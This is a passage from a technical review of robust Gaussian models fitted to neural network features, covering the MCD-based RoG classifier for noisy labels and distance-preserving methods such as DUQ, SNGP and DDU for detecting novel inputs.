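$$\bar\mu = (1-\delta)\mu + \delta\mu_{out}, \qquad \bar\Sigma = (1-\delta)\Sigma + \delta\Sigma_{out} + \delta(1-\delta)(\mu-\mu_{out})(\mu-\mu_{out})^\top$$

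The mean moves toward the wrong examples in proportion to their share. The last term of the covariance stretches the Gaussian in their direction, which makes them look less unusual than they are. If both groups have the same covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the fitted mean to the center of the wrong group is at most $(1-\delta)/\delta$, however far away that group lies. With 20% wrong labels, the limit is 4. In a space of 512 features, the squared distances average 512, so a difference of 4 is far too small to identify which examples are wrong.

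Statisticians call this masking. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) illustrates it with measurements of malic acid and proline, an amino acid, in 59 Italian wines. Distances based on the ordinary mean and covariance reveal three mild outliers, while those based on a robust fit reveal eight. The outliers also account for an apparent relationship between the two substances, whose correlation is −0.37 in the ordinary fit and 0.10 in the robust one.

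### Finding the most compact subset

The robust fit in the wine example is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator, which RoG also uses. The determinant that it minimises measures, up to a constant, the squared volume that the chosen points occupy. For a class with $N_c$ examples and $d$ features, the usual subset size is

$$K_c = \left\lfloor \frac{N_c+d+1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

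Nobody can search all the subsets. For a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 examples and 512 features, $K_c$ is 2,756, and the number of subsets of that size has almost 1,500 digits. RoG uses an approximation, which it applies to each class separately:

1. Draw $K_c$ of the examples at random.
2. Compute their mean and covariance.
3. Use these to compute the Mahalanobis distance of every example with that label, including those outside the subset.
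4. Keep the $K_c$ examples with the smallest distances, and compute their mean and covariance.

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat. Lee and colleagues stop after two rounds, then average the class covariances, weighted by subset size, to get the shared covariance.

An example with a single feature shows why this can work. Ten examples carry the label "cat". Seven are labelled correctly and have the values −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, while three are labelled wrongly and have the values 10, 11 and 12. The ordinary mean is 3.3 and the variance is 28.4, so 12 has a squared distance of only 2.7, below the 95% chi-squared threshold of 3.84. Suppose the subset size is 6 and the random draw produces −3, −1, 1, 3, 10 and 12, whose mean is 3.67. The six values closest to that mean are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are all labelled correctly. Their mean is 0.5 and their variance is 2.9. Another round selects the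 same six, so the procedure has converged, and 12 now has a squared distance of 45. The subset also leaves out −3, which was labelled correctly.

Hubert and colleagues explain that a round can never increase the determinant, so the procedure must eventually stop. But it may stop at a subset whose determinant is lower than that of similar subsets but not the lowest overall. The standard algorithm, FastMCD, therefore starts many times from random subsets of only $d+1$ points, runs two rounds from each, and continues only with the ten best. It starts with small subsets because they are more likely to contain no outliers. With two features and 40% wrong labels, a random set of three points has all correct labels about 22% of the time.

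That advantage disappears with 512 features. A starting set then needs 513 points, and the chance that all of them are correctly labeled is around $10^{-114}$. RoG's single large starting subset also contains wrong labels, in about the same share as the whole class. The first Gaussian is therefore nearly the ordinary fit, and wrongly labeled points can only be removed in the two rounds. Several starts would still offer some protection against a poor result.

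The selected examples lie closer together than the correct examples as a whole, so their covariance is too small. Statisticians usually multiply it by a constant to compensate. For RoG with a single layer and equal class priors, the constant does not change the predicted class, since it scales all the distances equally.

### How many wrong labels the estimator can withstand

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the data that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can make the estimate useless. A mean is useless if it can end up arbitrarily far from its original value, and a covariance if it can become arbitrarily large or so flat that it has no inverse. One sufficiently extreme point can ruin an ordinary mean, so with 5,000 examples its breakdown point is 0.02%.

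For the exact MCD estimator, Hubert and colleagues give the breakdown point as

$$\frac{\min(N_c-K_c+1,\; K_c-d)}{N_c}$$

provided that no more than $d$ points lie on a common flat surface of $d-1$ dimensions. With 5,000 examples, 512 features and a subset of 2,756, the two numbers in the minimum are 2,245 and 2,244. The breakdown point is therefore 2,244 out of 5,000, or 44.9%. It would be close to 50% with only a few features. More features require a larger subset, which leaves less room for outliers.

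This guarantee rules out only complete failure, so the estimate can still be somewhat wrong at levels well below 44.9%. The guarantee also applies to the exact estimator, and two rounds from one random start may not find the best subset.

CIFAR-100 poses a more basic problem because it has only 500 training examples per class. With 512 features, the formula gives a subset size of 506, which is more than the class contains. A smaller subset doesn't help, because the covariance matrix of so few points has no inverse and its determinant is zero, so the estimator can't use determinants to choose between subsets. Hubert and colleagues say the method needs more than $2d$ examples, here 1,024, and recommend more than $5d$, or 2,560.

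Lee and colleagues do not say how they dealt with this. One possible remedy is the estimator in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator* (Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues, 2017), which is designed for data with more dimensions than the subset has points. It mixes the subset's covariance with a fixed matrix that has an inverse. Another is to measure the distances with a covariance pooled over all 100 classes, which together have 50,000 examples. The CIFAR-100 results for networks with 512 features must come from a modification like these, so they support robust Gaussian fitting in general more than they support the estimator that Lee and colleagues define.

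### What the theorem proves

Lee and colleagues also proved that, under four assumptions, the MCD fit is better than the ordinary one:

1. The correctly labelled features of class $c$ have mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\sigma^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so they spread equally in every direction. The mislabelled features have mean $\mu_{out}$ and covariance $\sigma_{out}^2 I$.
2. All classes have the same number of examples, the same share $\delta_{out}$ of wrong labels, and the same share $\delta_{mcd}$ of examples kept by the estimator.
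3. The mislabelled examples are more widely scattered than the correct ones, so $\sigma_{out}^2 > \sigma^2$.
4. There are not too many of them: $\delta_{out} < 1-\delta_{mcd}$.

As the training set grows, the MCD mean then converges to the true class mean, while the ordinary mean remains off by $\delta_{out}$ times the distance between $\mu_c$ and $\mu_{out}$. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoG generalises better than a classifier based on the ordinary estimates.

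The role of the last two assumptions is easy to see from the covariance of a subset in which a share $q$ of the labels is wrong:

$$\left[(1-q)\sigma^2 + q\sigma_{out}^2\right] I + q(1-q)(\mu_c-\mu_{out})(\mu_c-\mu_{out})^\top$$

If the wrong examples are more scattered, any value of $q$ above zero increases the determinant, so the best subset contains none of them. The fourth assumption ensures enough correct examples to fill the subset. This calculation treats the subset as a random sample from each group, but the actual estimator picks individual points, so a mislabelled example near the class mean will stay in.

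The experiments break some of these assumptions. With 5,000 examples in each class and a subset of 2,756, the fourth assumption allows at most 44.9% wrong labels, but Lee and colleagues tested uniform noise at 60%, where the theorem no longer applies. Only 2,000 examples in each class are then correct, so even the best subset contains 756 wrong ones, or 27%, which is still much lower than 60%. The 3,000 wrong examples also come from nine different classes, about 333 from each, so the correct examples remain by far the largest cluster and still form a compact group that the estimator can look for.

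Flip noise violates the third assumption. If all the wrong examples labelled "cat" are dogs, they form a separate cluster about as compact as the cats. The last term of the formula still helps because, with equal spreads, the determinant is lowest when the subset is all cats or all dogs, and highest when it is an even mixture. At 40% flip noise there are 3,000 cats and 2,000 dogs, so a subset of 2,756 can be all cats but not all dogs. The exact estimator should therefore succeed even though the assumption fails. The task is harder for the approximation, because its random start contains about 40% dogs, close to the worst mixture.

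Luo, Chen and colleagues, in *Estimating Per-Class Statistics for Label Noise Learning*, object that real features need not be Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, and that the selected subset may still contain wrong labels. Their rival method skips the selection and corrects the class statistics using estimated rates of each kind of labelling error. In their small simulation with two classes, 1,000 examples and 30% wrong labels, the ordinary mean of one class was off by 1.62. RoG reduced the error only to 1.25, even though 30% is below the breakdown point, while their method reduced it to 0.36.

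They also compared RoG's estimates on CIFAR-10 with values computed from the true labels. The error in the class means rose from 2.55 with clean labels to 9.13 at 60% uniform noise, and the error in the inverse covariance rose from 9.22 to 60.65. With clean labels, the ordinary estimates would match the true values exactly, so the errors there come from RoG's selection. RoG is far from recovering the clean Gaussians, but it can still classify well because the correct class only has to be the nearest one.

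### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

The method has one more part. Like the 2018 detector, it can use several layers of the network, fitting a separate set of Gaussians to each. It then averages their class probabilities:

$$P(y=c\mid x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, P(y=c\mid f_\ell(x))$$

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ are positive and add up to one. RoG sets them to maximize the probability of the labels in a validation set, which can also contain wrong labels, according to Luo and colleagues. This requires less than fitting the detector's layer weights, which needed examples of novel inputs. Earlier layers may help because wrong labels affect them less, though they also separate the classes less well.

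Lee and colleagues measured the effect of each part on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform noise.

| Classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 55.42% |
| Gaussians with ordinary mean and covariance | 60.14% |
| Gaussians with MCD | 67.67% |
| Gaussians with MCD, several layers | 75.45% |

Replacing the softmax with ordinary Gaussians adds 4.7 percentage points, MCD (the robust estimator) adds another 7.5, and the extra layers add 7.8. MCD accounts for less than half of the total gain of 20 points. All three changes were made after the network had been trained, and the theorem does not cover this noise level.

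The gain from ordinary Gaussians makes sense under uniform noise. The mislabeled examples in each class are then a mixture of all the other classes, so every class mean moves toward roughly the same central point. The means end up closer together but in much the same arrangement. Theoretical work on discriminant analysis under label noise covers when such symmetrical errors leave the class boundaries unchanged.

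### Other kinds of noise

Flip noise produced both the largest gain and one of the smaller ones. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, RoG raised a DenseNet's accuracy from 56.29% to 86.42%, but a ResNet's only from 58.13% to 61.56%. The two softmax classifiers had about equally low accuracy, so their accuracy did not predict how much RoG would help. When Luo and colleagues repeated this kind of test with an 18-layer ResNet, accuracy rose from 59.07% to 70.98%.

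The spread may arise because 40% flip noise leaves the estimator little margin. With 512 features, the correct examples outnumber the places in the subset by only 244. Whether two rounds are enough to remove the wrong cluster could then depend on small differences between networks in how far apart the two clusters lie. Running more rounds, or starting several times, would test this.

The gains were mostly small on semantic noise, where a weak classifier had supplied the wrong labels. RoG should be least effective against this kind of error. The weak classifier labels a cat as a dog because the photograph resembles a dog, so the photograph's features may well lie near the dog cluster, where a method that looks for outliers will accept it. The errors also follow a consistent rule, which the network can learn as if it were part of the task, whereas uniform noise has no such rule and the network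 can only memorise it example by example.

Lee and colleagues also reported better accuracy with open-set noise, where the mislabelled examples belong to none of the classes. Relabelling cannot correct these examples, but leaving them out of the fit can help. Pictures of unrelated objects are also more likely to be widely scattered, as the theorem requires, than pictures of dogs all labelled "cat".

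### Adding RoG to training methods that resist noise

Because RoG works on a finished network, people can combine it with methods that make training more robust. One such method, Co-teaching, trains two networks side by side. Each picks the examples with a small loss, which are more likely to have correct labels, and passes them to the other for training. Lee and colleagues found that RoG improved the accuracy of networks trained this way.

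Luo and colleagues repeated the combination on CIFAR-10 with three runs per setting, and their results are more mixed.

| Training labels | Plain training | Plain + RoG | Co-teaching | Co-teaching + RoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94.07% | 93.99% | 94.04% | 94.01% |
| Uniform noise, 20% | 84.05% | 87.72% | 91.17% | 90.07% |
| Uniform noise, 40% | 67.34% | 81.31% | 85.88% | 85.41% |
| Uniform noise, 60% | 41.14% | 66.50% | 70.25% | 78.47% |
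| Flip noise, 20% | 81.41% | 89.64% | 91.49% | 91.08% |
| Flip noise, 40% | 59.07% | 70.98% | 70.36% | 78.92% |

After plain training, RoG raised accuracy at every noise level, by up to 25 points. After Co-teaching, it added more than 8 points in the two hardest cases and slightly reduced accuracy in the others. Co-teaching alone beat plain training with RoG in every noisy case except 40% flip noise, where the two were nearly equal. Someone who can retrain the network therefore has good reason to start with Co-teaching, and to add RoG if the labels are very noisy.

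The small losses at moderate noise make sense because RoG discards about 45% of each class whatever the noise level. At 20% noise, at most 1,000 of the 2,244 examples discarded from each class can have wrong labels, so RoG also discards at least 1,244 correctly labeled ones. Co-teaching has also kept many of the wrong labels from influencing the softmax, which leaves less for RoG to correct.

Luo and colleagues also applied RoG after training with three newer methods: JoCoR, which trains two networks to make similar predictions; ASL, which uses a different loss; and ROBOT, which estimates how often each class receives each wrong label. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over the same six label settings.

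| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | +10.51 | +7.94 |
| Co-teaching | +2.44 | −0.76 |
| JoCoR | −0.21 | +0.77 |
| ASL | −1.58 | −0.36 |
| ROBOT | −0.77 | +0.39 |

(The paper prints the average for ROBOT on CIFAR-100 as a loss of 0.39, but its individual results average to a gain of 0.39.) Some of the individual changes behind the averages are large. At 40% flip noise on CIFAR-10, RoG lowered the ASL network's accuracy from 75.43% to 66.91% and the JoCoR network's from 81.83% to 75.12%.

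These comparisons are somewhat unfavorable to RoG, because Luo and colleagues had a competing method to promote and, at least in their Co-teaching tests, used only the penultimate features. The version with several layers, which had added 7.8 points for Lee and colleagues, might have done better. But the same implementation produced large gains after plain training, so a faulty estimator is unlikely to explain why the gains mostly vanish after robust training.

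Labels with real errors gave similar results. CIFAR-10N pairs the CIFAR-10 photographs with five sets of labels from crowd workers. Adding RoG to Co-teaching raised accuracy on all five by 0.15 to 1.16 points, with the largest gain on the worst labels. On CIFAR-100N, the equivalent for CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 58.73% to 58.49%. On WebVision, a collection of photographs from web searches, it fell from 69.60% to 67.68%. People confuse classes that look alike, so these errors probably resemble semantic noise more than uniform noise.

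### The cost when the labels are correct

RoG can reduce accuracy when the training labels are already correct. With clean CIFAR-100 labels, it lowered the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' DenseNet from 75.69% to 72.67%. The robust estimator may not be the main cause, since ordinary Gaussians lowered a DenseNet's accuracy by 3.6 points on the same data in the 2018 experiments. Luo and colleagues found losses of 0.8 to 3.3 points on clean CIFAR-100 with all five training methods, and losses of about half a point or less on clean CIFAR-10.

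They explain this by the softmax layer's greater freedom in setting its weights. Training adjusts those weights and the features together to minimise the loss. RoG keeps the features but replaces the weights with $\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c$, a more restricted form. If the original weights were the best available for those features, the replacement cannot achieve a lower loss. This argument concerns loss on the training data, and accuracy on new examples can still rise or fall, as it did in 2018.

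The same trade-off appears on data with far fewer features. Luo and colleagues tested RoG on small tables of measurements with two classes each, including records of heart disease and credit applications. When 40% of the labels in each class were wrong, RoG was more accurate than an ordinary network on all five tables in their main comparison, by between 0.1 and 5.2 points. With correct labels, it was less accurate on three of the five, including one where it was 3.3 points lower.

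Whether to use RoG therefore depends on how many labels are wrong, which people often don't know. For uniform noise, they can compare the two classifiers on held-out examples without correcting any labels. If a share $\varepsilon$ of those labels is wrong and there are $C$ classes, a classifier with true accuracy $a$ will agree with the noisy labels on an expected share

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \frac{\varepsilon}{C-1}\,(1-a)$$

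of the examples. This increases with $a$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $(C-1)/C$, so the more accurate classifier also has the higher expected agreement. Flip and semantic noise offer no such assurance, because a classifier that has learned the labelling errors will agree with them on the held-out examples too.

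## The view that the network must be trained to keep novel inputs apart

Lee and colleagues' detector and their robust classifier both use a finished network's features without changing them. Several researchers at Oxford and Google accept the Gaussian fit but object to relying on ordinary training, which they argue can give novel inputs the same features as familiar ones, so that no score can separate them. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, suggested that this might be why the 2018 detector had needed an input change, scores from many layers and tuning on novel examples. They constrain the network during training so that different inputs keep different features, and only then fit the Gaussians.

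### How features collapse

If wheels are enough to separate lorries from cats, training does not require the network to record anything else. The network may then give a photograph of a wheelbarrow the same features as a lorry, a problem called feature collapse.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, made it visible in two dimensions. They trained a network to separate two clouds of points, then fed it a grid of unrelated points covering the rest of the plane. The network squeezed the plane onto what was nearly a single line, and a point that had been far from both clouds landed on one of them. A second network, trained with the constraints described below, kept the points in roughly their original arrangement.

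Their network ended in a Gaussian process, a model whose predictions become uncertain away from the training data. They proved that its training objective contains a term that favors features that line up, so training encourages collapse. An ordinary softmax objective has no such term, so for the classifiers most people use, the argument is only that nothing prevents collapse. How often it happens has to be measured by experiment.

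### Keeping distances within bounds

The proposed cure is a condition on how the network $f$ treats every pair of inputs:

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; d_F(f(x_1),f(x_2)) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2)$$

Here $d_I$ is the distance between two inputs, $d_F$ is the distance between their features, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. Such a function is called bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound prevents collapse. If $K_L$ is 0.1, for example, two inputs 50 units apart must have features at least 5 units apart. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large change in the features, which would make the network generalise badly.

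Residual connections provide a cheap way to approximate this. A block of layers with such a connection adds its result to its own input, so it computes $h(x) = x + g(x)$. Suppose that $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $\alpha$ below 1. Then the change in $g$ is too small to cancel the change in $x$:

$$\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\| \ge \|x_1-x_2\| - \|g(x_1)-g(x_2)\| \ge (1-\alpha)\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

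The same reasoning gives an upper bound of $1+\alpha$. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) apply this to a whole network of $m$ blocks, for which the constants are $(1-\alpha)^m$ and $(1+\alpha)^m$.

Spectral normalisation limits how much the weight matrices in $g$ can stretch a vector. The maximum factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. After each training step, the algorithm estimates this norm and, if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit $c$, scales the matrix down so that the estimate equals $c$.

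The resulting guarantee is weak. A Wide-ResNet with 28 layers, the image network in most of these experiments, has twelve residual blocks. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the guarantee allows these blocks together to shrink distances by a factor of up to 4,096 or stretch them by a factor of up to about 130. In practice people don't even keep $\alpha$ below 1. van Amersfoort and colleagues set $c$ to 3, at which the inequality gives no lower bound. Liu and colleagues want an adjustable limit because other parts of the network, such as batch normalisation, also rescale distances. van Amersfoort and colleagues found batch normalisation layers that could stretch distances by a factor of about 12, and they concede that the layers that shrink the image are not bi-Lipschitz.

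No classifier of this kind could satisfy the condition for all possible images. The Wide-ResNet reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour photograph to 640 features, and no continuous function can do that while keeping every input distinct. The hope is that the condition roughly holds among the images people actually encounter.

### DUQ and SNGP

Two earlier methods combined the constraint with a new output layer. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) introduced DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which replaces the softmax with one centroid per class. DUQ predicts the class with the nearest centroid and treats an input far from all of them as novel. To enforce the constraint, it penalises the network during training when the output is too sensitive or too insensitive to the input. On a toy problem with two interlocking crescents,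 the uncertainty estimates were clearly worse without the penalty, or with a penalty against only one of the two faults.

DUQ is hard to train. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that it took 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary network, and Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same difficulty, which was resolved only by switching to spectral normalisation and tuning carefully.

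SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), from Liu and colleagues, combines spectral normalisation with an approximate Gaussian process as the output layer. They also tested each half alone, measuring detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 100% is again perfect. When trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, an ordinary network scored 88.2%, one with spectral normalisation alone 87.9%, one with the new output layer alone 87.6%, and one with both 92.3%. This fits the theory, which predicts that preserving distances helps only if the output layer uses them. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10, where either half alone raised the score from 78.1% to more than 97%, and both together reached 99.0%.

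### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the special output layers were necessary. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2023, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. It then fits a Gaussian to each class, with two differences from the 2018 detector. Each class gets its own covariance $\hat\Sigma_c$, and the sign of novelty is a low density under the whole mixture:

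$$q(f) = \sum_c \hat\pi_c\, \mathcal N(f;\hat\mu_c,\hat\Sigma_c)$$

DDU uses the softmax separately, to identify ambiguous inputs. The softmax entropy, $-\sum_c P(y=c\mid x)\log P(y=c\mid x)$, is high when several classes are about equally probable, as with a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9. DDU checks the density first. If the density is low, DDU treats the input as novel, and the softmax output should not be trusted. If it is high, the entropy shows whether the input is clear or ambiguous. The points $(0,1)$ and $(2,0)$ in the two-dimensional example differed in this way.

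A single Gaussian mixture could in principle give both the feature density and the class probabilities, but Mukhoti and colleagues show that the mixture that best fits the density will not generally give the best class probabilities.

DDU needs no novel examples, input changes or extra layers, but it does need a network trained for the purpose, so it cannot simply be applied to somebody else's classifier. The shortage of data that affected RoG on CIFAR-100 also affects DDU's separate covariances, and the algorithm in Mukhoti and colleagues' paper includes no correction for this.

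### What the experiments found

To test whether DDU can distinguish novelty from ambiguity, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST. Half of it is ordinary handwritten digits, and half is ambiguous ones, which they made by blending two digits inside an image generator. They used pictures of clothes as the novel inputs.

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.23% | 71.41% |
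| VGG-16 | 84.04% | 89.01% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.01% | 99.91% |

The entropy does not separate clothes from ambiguous digits in any of the three networks. The density separates them almost perfectly, but only in the constrained network. The comparison cannot show which constraint is responsible, because the networks differ in many other ways (LeNet dates from 1998) and none of them is a ResNet without spectral normalisation.

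The distinction matters when choosing which images to have labeled. In a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one, labeling low-density images brought a network to 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while labeling high-entropy images never got one beyond about 50%.

The main results come from the Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. The figures are AUROCs.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
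|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.44% | 89.39% | 88.42% |
| DUQ | 93.71% | 85.92% | 86.83% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.13% | 89.97% |
| DDU | 97.86% | 91.34% | 91.07% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 97.73% | 92.13% | 90.06% |

DDU beat both methods it simplifies and roughly matched the ensemble, which averages the outputs of five separately trained networks and so takes five times as much compute to train and run. Its absolute performance was lower on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, DDU reached an AUROC of 59.4% at detecting ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool classifiers, compared with 50.7% for softmax entropy.

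### Whether spectral normalisation is what helps

Mukhoti and colleagues also fitted the Gaussians to the same Wide-ResNet trained without spectral normalisation, and these results are less kind to their explanation.

| Familiar and novel data | Softmax entropy, no normalisation | Density, no normalisation | Density, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 94.44% | 96.08% | 97.86% |
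| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.39% | 90.94% | 91.34% |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 88.42% | 90.62% | 91.07% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 77.42% | 87.54% | 87.53% |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 81.53% | 78.13% | 83.13% |

The Gaussians alone account for nearly half of the gain in the first row and all of the ten-point gain in the fourth. Spectral normalisation makes a large difference only in the last row, where, without it, the density did worse than softmax entropy. Even there, softmax entropy in the normalised network reaches 82.57%, so the density adds little.

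The Wide-ResNet did nearly as well without spectral normalisation, so Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the residual connections may matter more. To show that the density works poorly without these constraints, they also tested VGG-16, which has no residual connections. After training on CIFAR-10, it scored only 89.25% on house numbers, and 89.62% with spectral normalisation. But VGG-16 is also the weaker classifier, with 93.6% accuracy against 96.0%, so the missing constraints may not explain its lower score. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' most dramatic result has a similar flaw. One of their Gaussian process methods went from an AUROC of 49.8%, no better than chance, to 95.9% with the constraints, but they also changed the network from a VGG-19 to a Wide-ResNet.

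The ResNet that Lee and colleagues used in 2018 already had residual connections. If these are the main protection against feature collapse, then collapse is a poor explanation for the weakness of the plain Mahalanobis score in that work.

Later tests mostly agree that spectral normalisation adds little. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) found that it made almost no difference for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and cited this as a reason to apply such methods to ordinary pretrained networks. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, examined two related methods, though not DDU. They attributed most of the protection against collapse to the residual connections. The full constraint improved detection on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on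 CIFAR-100 or tissue images.

The constrained networks also classified changed versions of familiar images less accurately. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a digit classifier that must keep colour in its features and then does worse when the colours change. Classifiers generalise partly by discarding irrelevant detail, which the lower bound prevents. Pretraining helped detection more than the constraint did. For one of the two methods, pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet raised its average detection score from 80.0% to 90.2%, much as Fort and colleagues had found with transformers.

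A stricter version of the constraint might still do better. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes a network that lets the designer set both bounds exactly, and reports that it improved DUQ's detection of novel inputs. The test used small greyscale pictures of clothes, digits and letters.

### Novel inputs and wrong answers

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested these methods on a different task. They degraded familiar images step by step with noise, blur and similar corruptions, and checked whether each method's uncertainty was higher where the network's answer was wrong. They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using corrupted photographs and a driving simulator with changing weather and times of day. The table gives the AUROC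 for telling wrong answers from right ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street photographs | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| DDU | 67.3% | 63.5% | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 86.3% |

DDU came last of these four everywhere, and in the simulator it did worse than guessing. SNGP also uses spectral normalisation, so that constraint is unlikely to be the cause. Postels and colleagues attribute the poor results to the density, which ignores what the classifier predicts. Features contain much information that has no bearing on whether the prediction is right.

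These findings are consistent with the results on novelty detection, where Postels and colleagues agree that such methods do well. Mukhoti and colleagues also used corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but counted every one as novel, and DDU came out ahead. Flagging a blurred cat that the network still recognises counts as a success in their test but as a mistake in the other. Still, DDU's rule is to distrust the softmax whenever the density is low. On mildly degraded images, that rule would reject many correct answers, and softmax entropy, which DDU already computes, would be the better guide.

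Postels and colleagues also varied how strongly they constrained the networks to preserve distances. If preserving distances improved the uncertainty estimates, a stronger constraint should generally make them better. They found no such relationship for DUQ, SNGP or DDU, either for spotting errors or for detecting novel inputs. They suspect the problem is how distance is measured, since the bounds apply to differences between pixels. Shifting a photograph slightly to one side changes most of its pixels without changing what it shows.

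### Whether classes should be compact

A separate dispute concerns the familiar classes. When training continues long after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, the features of each class move closer to the class mean, and the means spread out until the angle between every pair is the same. Researchers call this neural collapse, which is easily confused with feature collapse, a term for where the network places novel inputs.

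Tightening the classes helps the Gaussian fit detect novel inputs only if those inputs move proportionally less toward the class means. If the spread of every class shrinks tenfold and a novel input stays where it was, its squared Mahalanobis distance grows a hundredfold and it becomes easy to detect. If its distance to the nearest mean also shrinks tenfold, its score does not change, and if that distance shrinks more, the input becomes harder to detect. The covariance comes from training examples, so if their spread shrinks more than that of familiar test images, those test images also start to look novel.

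Some training losses are designed to tighten the classes. Centre loss adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance between an example's features and the centre of its class. The penalty falls as a class tightens, whatever its shape, and is smallest when the whole class sits on a single point. It therefore does not necessarily make the classes Gaussian, even though it equals, apart from constants, the negative log density of a round Gaussian with a fixed width. DUQ's training also pulls each class toward its centroid, which its designers regard as an advantage.

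Ray's *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives the opposite advice. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss and tested both versions on house numbers, 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes and random noise. Centre loss made the classes about three times as compact and raised accuracy slightly, from 93.11% to 93.40%, but it lowered the average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%.

The difference is 1.2 points, from one training run of each version. Ray repeated the version with centre loss using five random seeds, and its average AUROC ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, a spread twice the size of the supposed effect. Ray ran the version without centre loss only once. Its result is slightly above the best of the five, which is suggestive but could easily be luck.

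The experiment also tests the Gaussian fit only indirectly, because Ray's final score comes from a small extra network that combines the Mahalanobis distance with two other measures. Ray trained this network on noise and on 5,000 house-number images that were not used for testing. The gap was about the same on CIFAR-100 images, which were not used in that training, at 89.55% against 90.79%. The paper also describes a rise from 93.66% to 93.77% as a reduction, and credits the house-number images with an improvement on house numbers that its own table contradicts.

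Ray suggests that centre loss squeezes the space between the classes and that it makes the covariance hard to invert reliably, but tests neither explanation. The first fits badly with Ray's measurement that the gaps between classes grew relative to the spread within each class. A full training run takes less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so repeating the version without centre loss on the same five seeds would quickly show whether there is an effect to explain.

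## The view that one Gaussian per class should be replaced

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty changes how the network is trained and keeps the Gaussians. Other researchers use an ordinary network's features but replace the model fitted to them, arguing that one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance describes real features badly. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied the Henze-Zirkler test, a standard check for multivariate normality, and rejected normality for every class at the 5% level. With thousands of examples per class, such a test also rejects normality over small departures that would hardly affect detection. The case for replacing the Gaussians therefore depends on finding a model that detects novel inputs better, and there are at least four candidates.

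### Separate covariances and several Gaussians per class

The smallest change is to give each class its own covariance. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) argued for this in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, using a network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The network's two outputs form two clusters of clearly different shape, which a shared covariance cannot describe.

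The squared distance alone is then no longer a fair score, because a very wide Gaussian makes every input look close. The log density corrects for width. Apart from constants, the novelty score becomes

$$\min_c \left[ (f-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma_c^{-1}(f-\hat\mu_c) + \log\det\hat\Sigma_c \right]$$

A mixture represents each class as $\sum_m \pi_{cm}\,\mathcal N(f;\mu_{cm},\Sigma_{cm})$, assuming only that the class consists of a few Gaussian clusters. Ahuja and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters.

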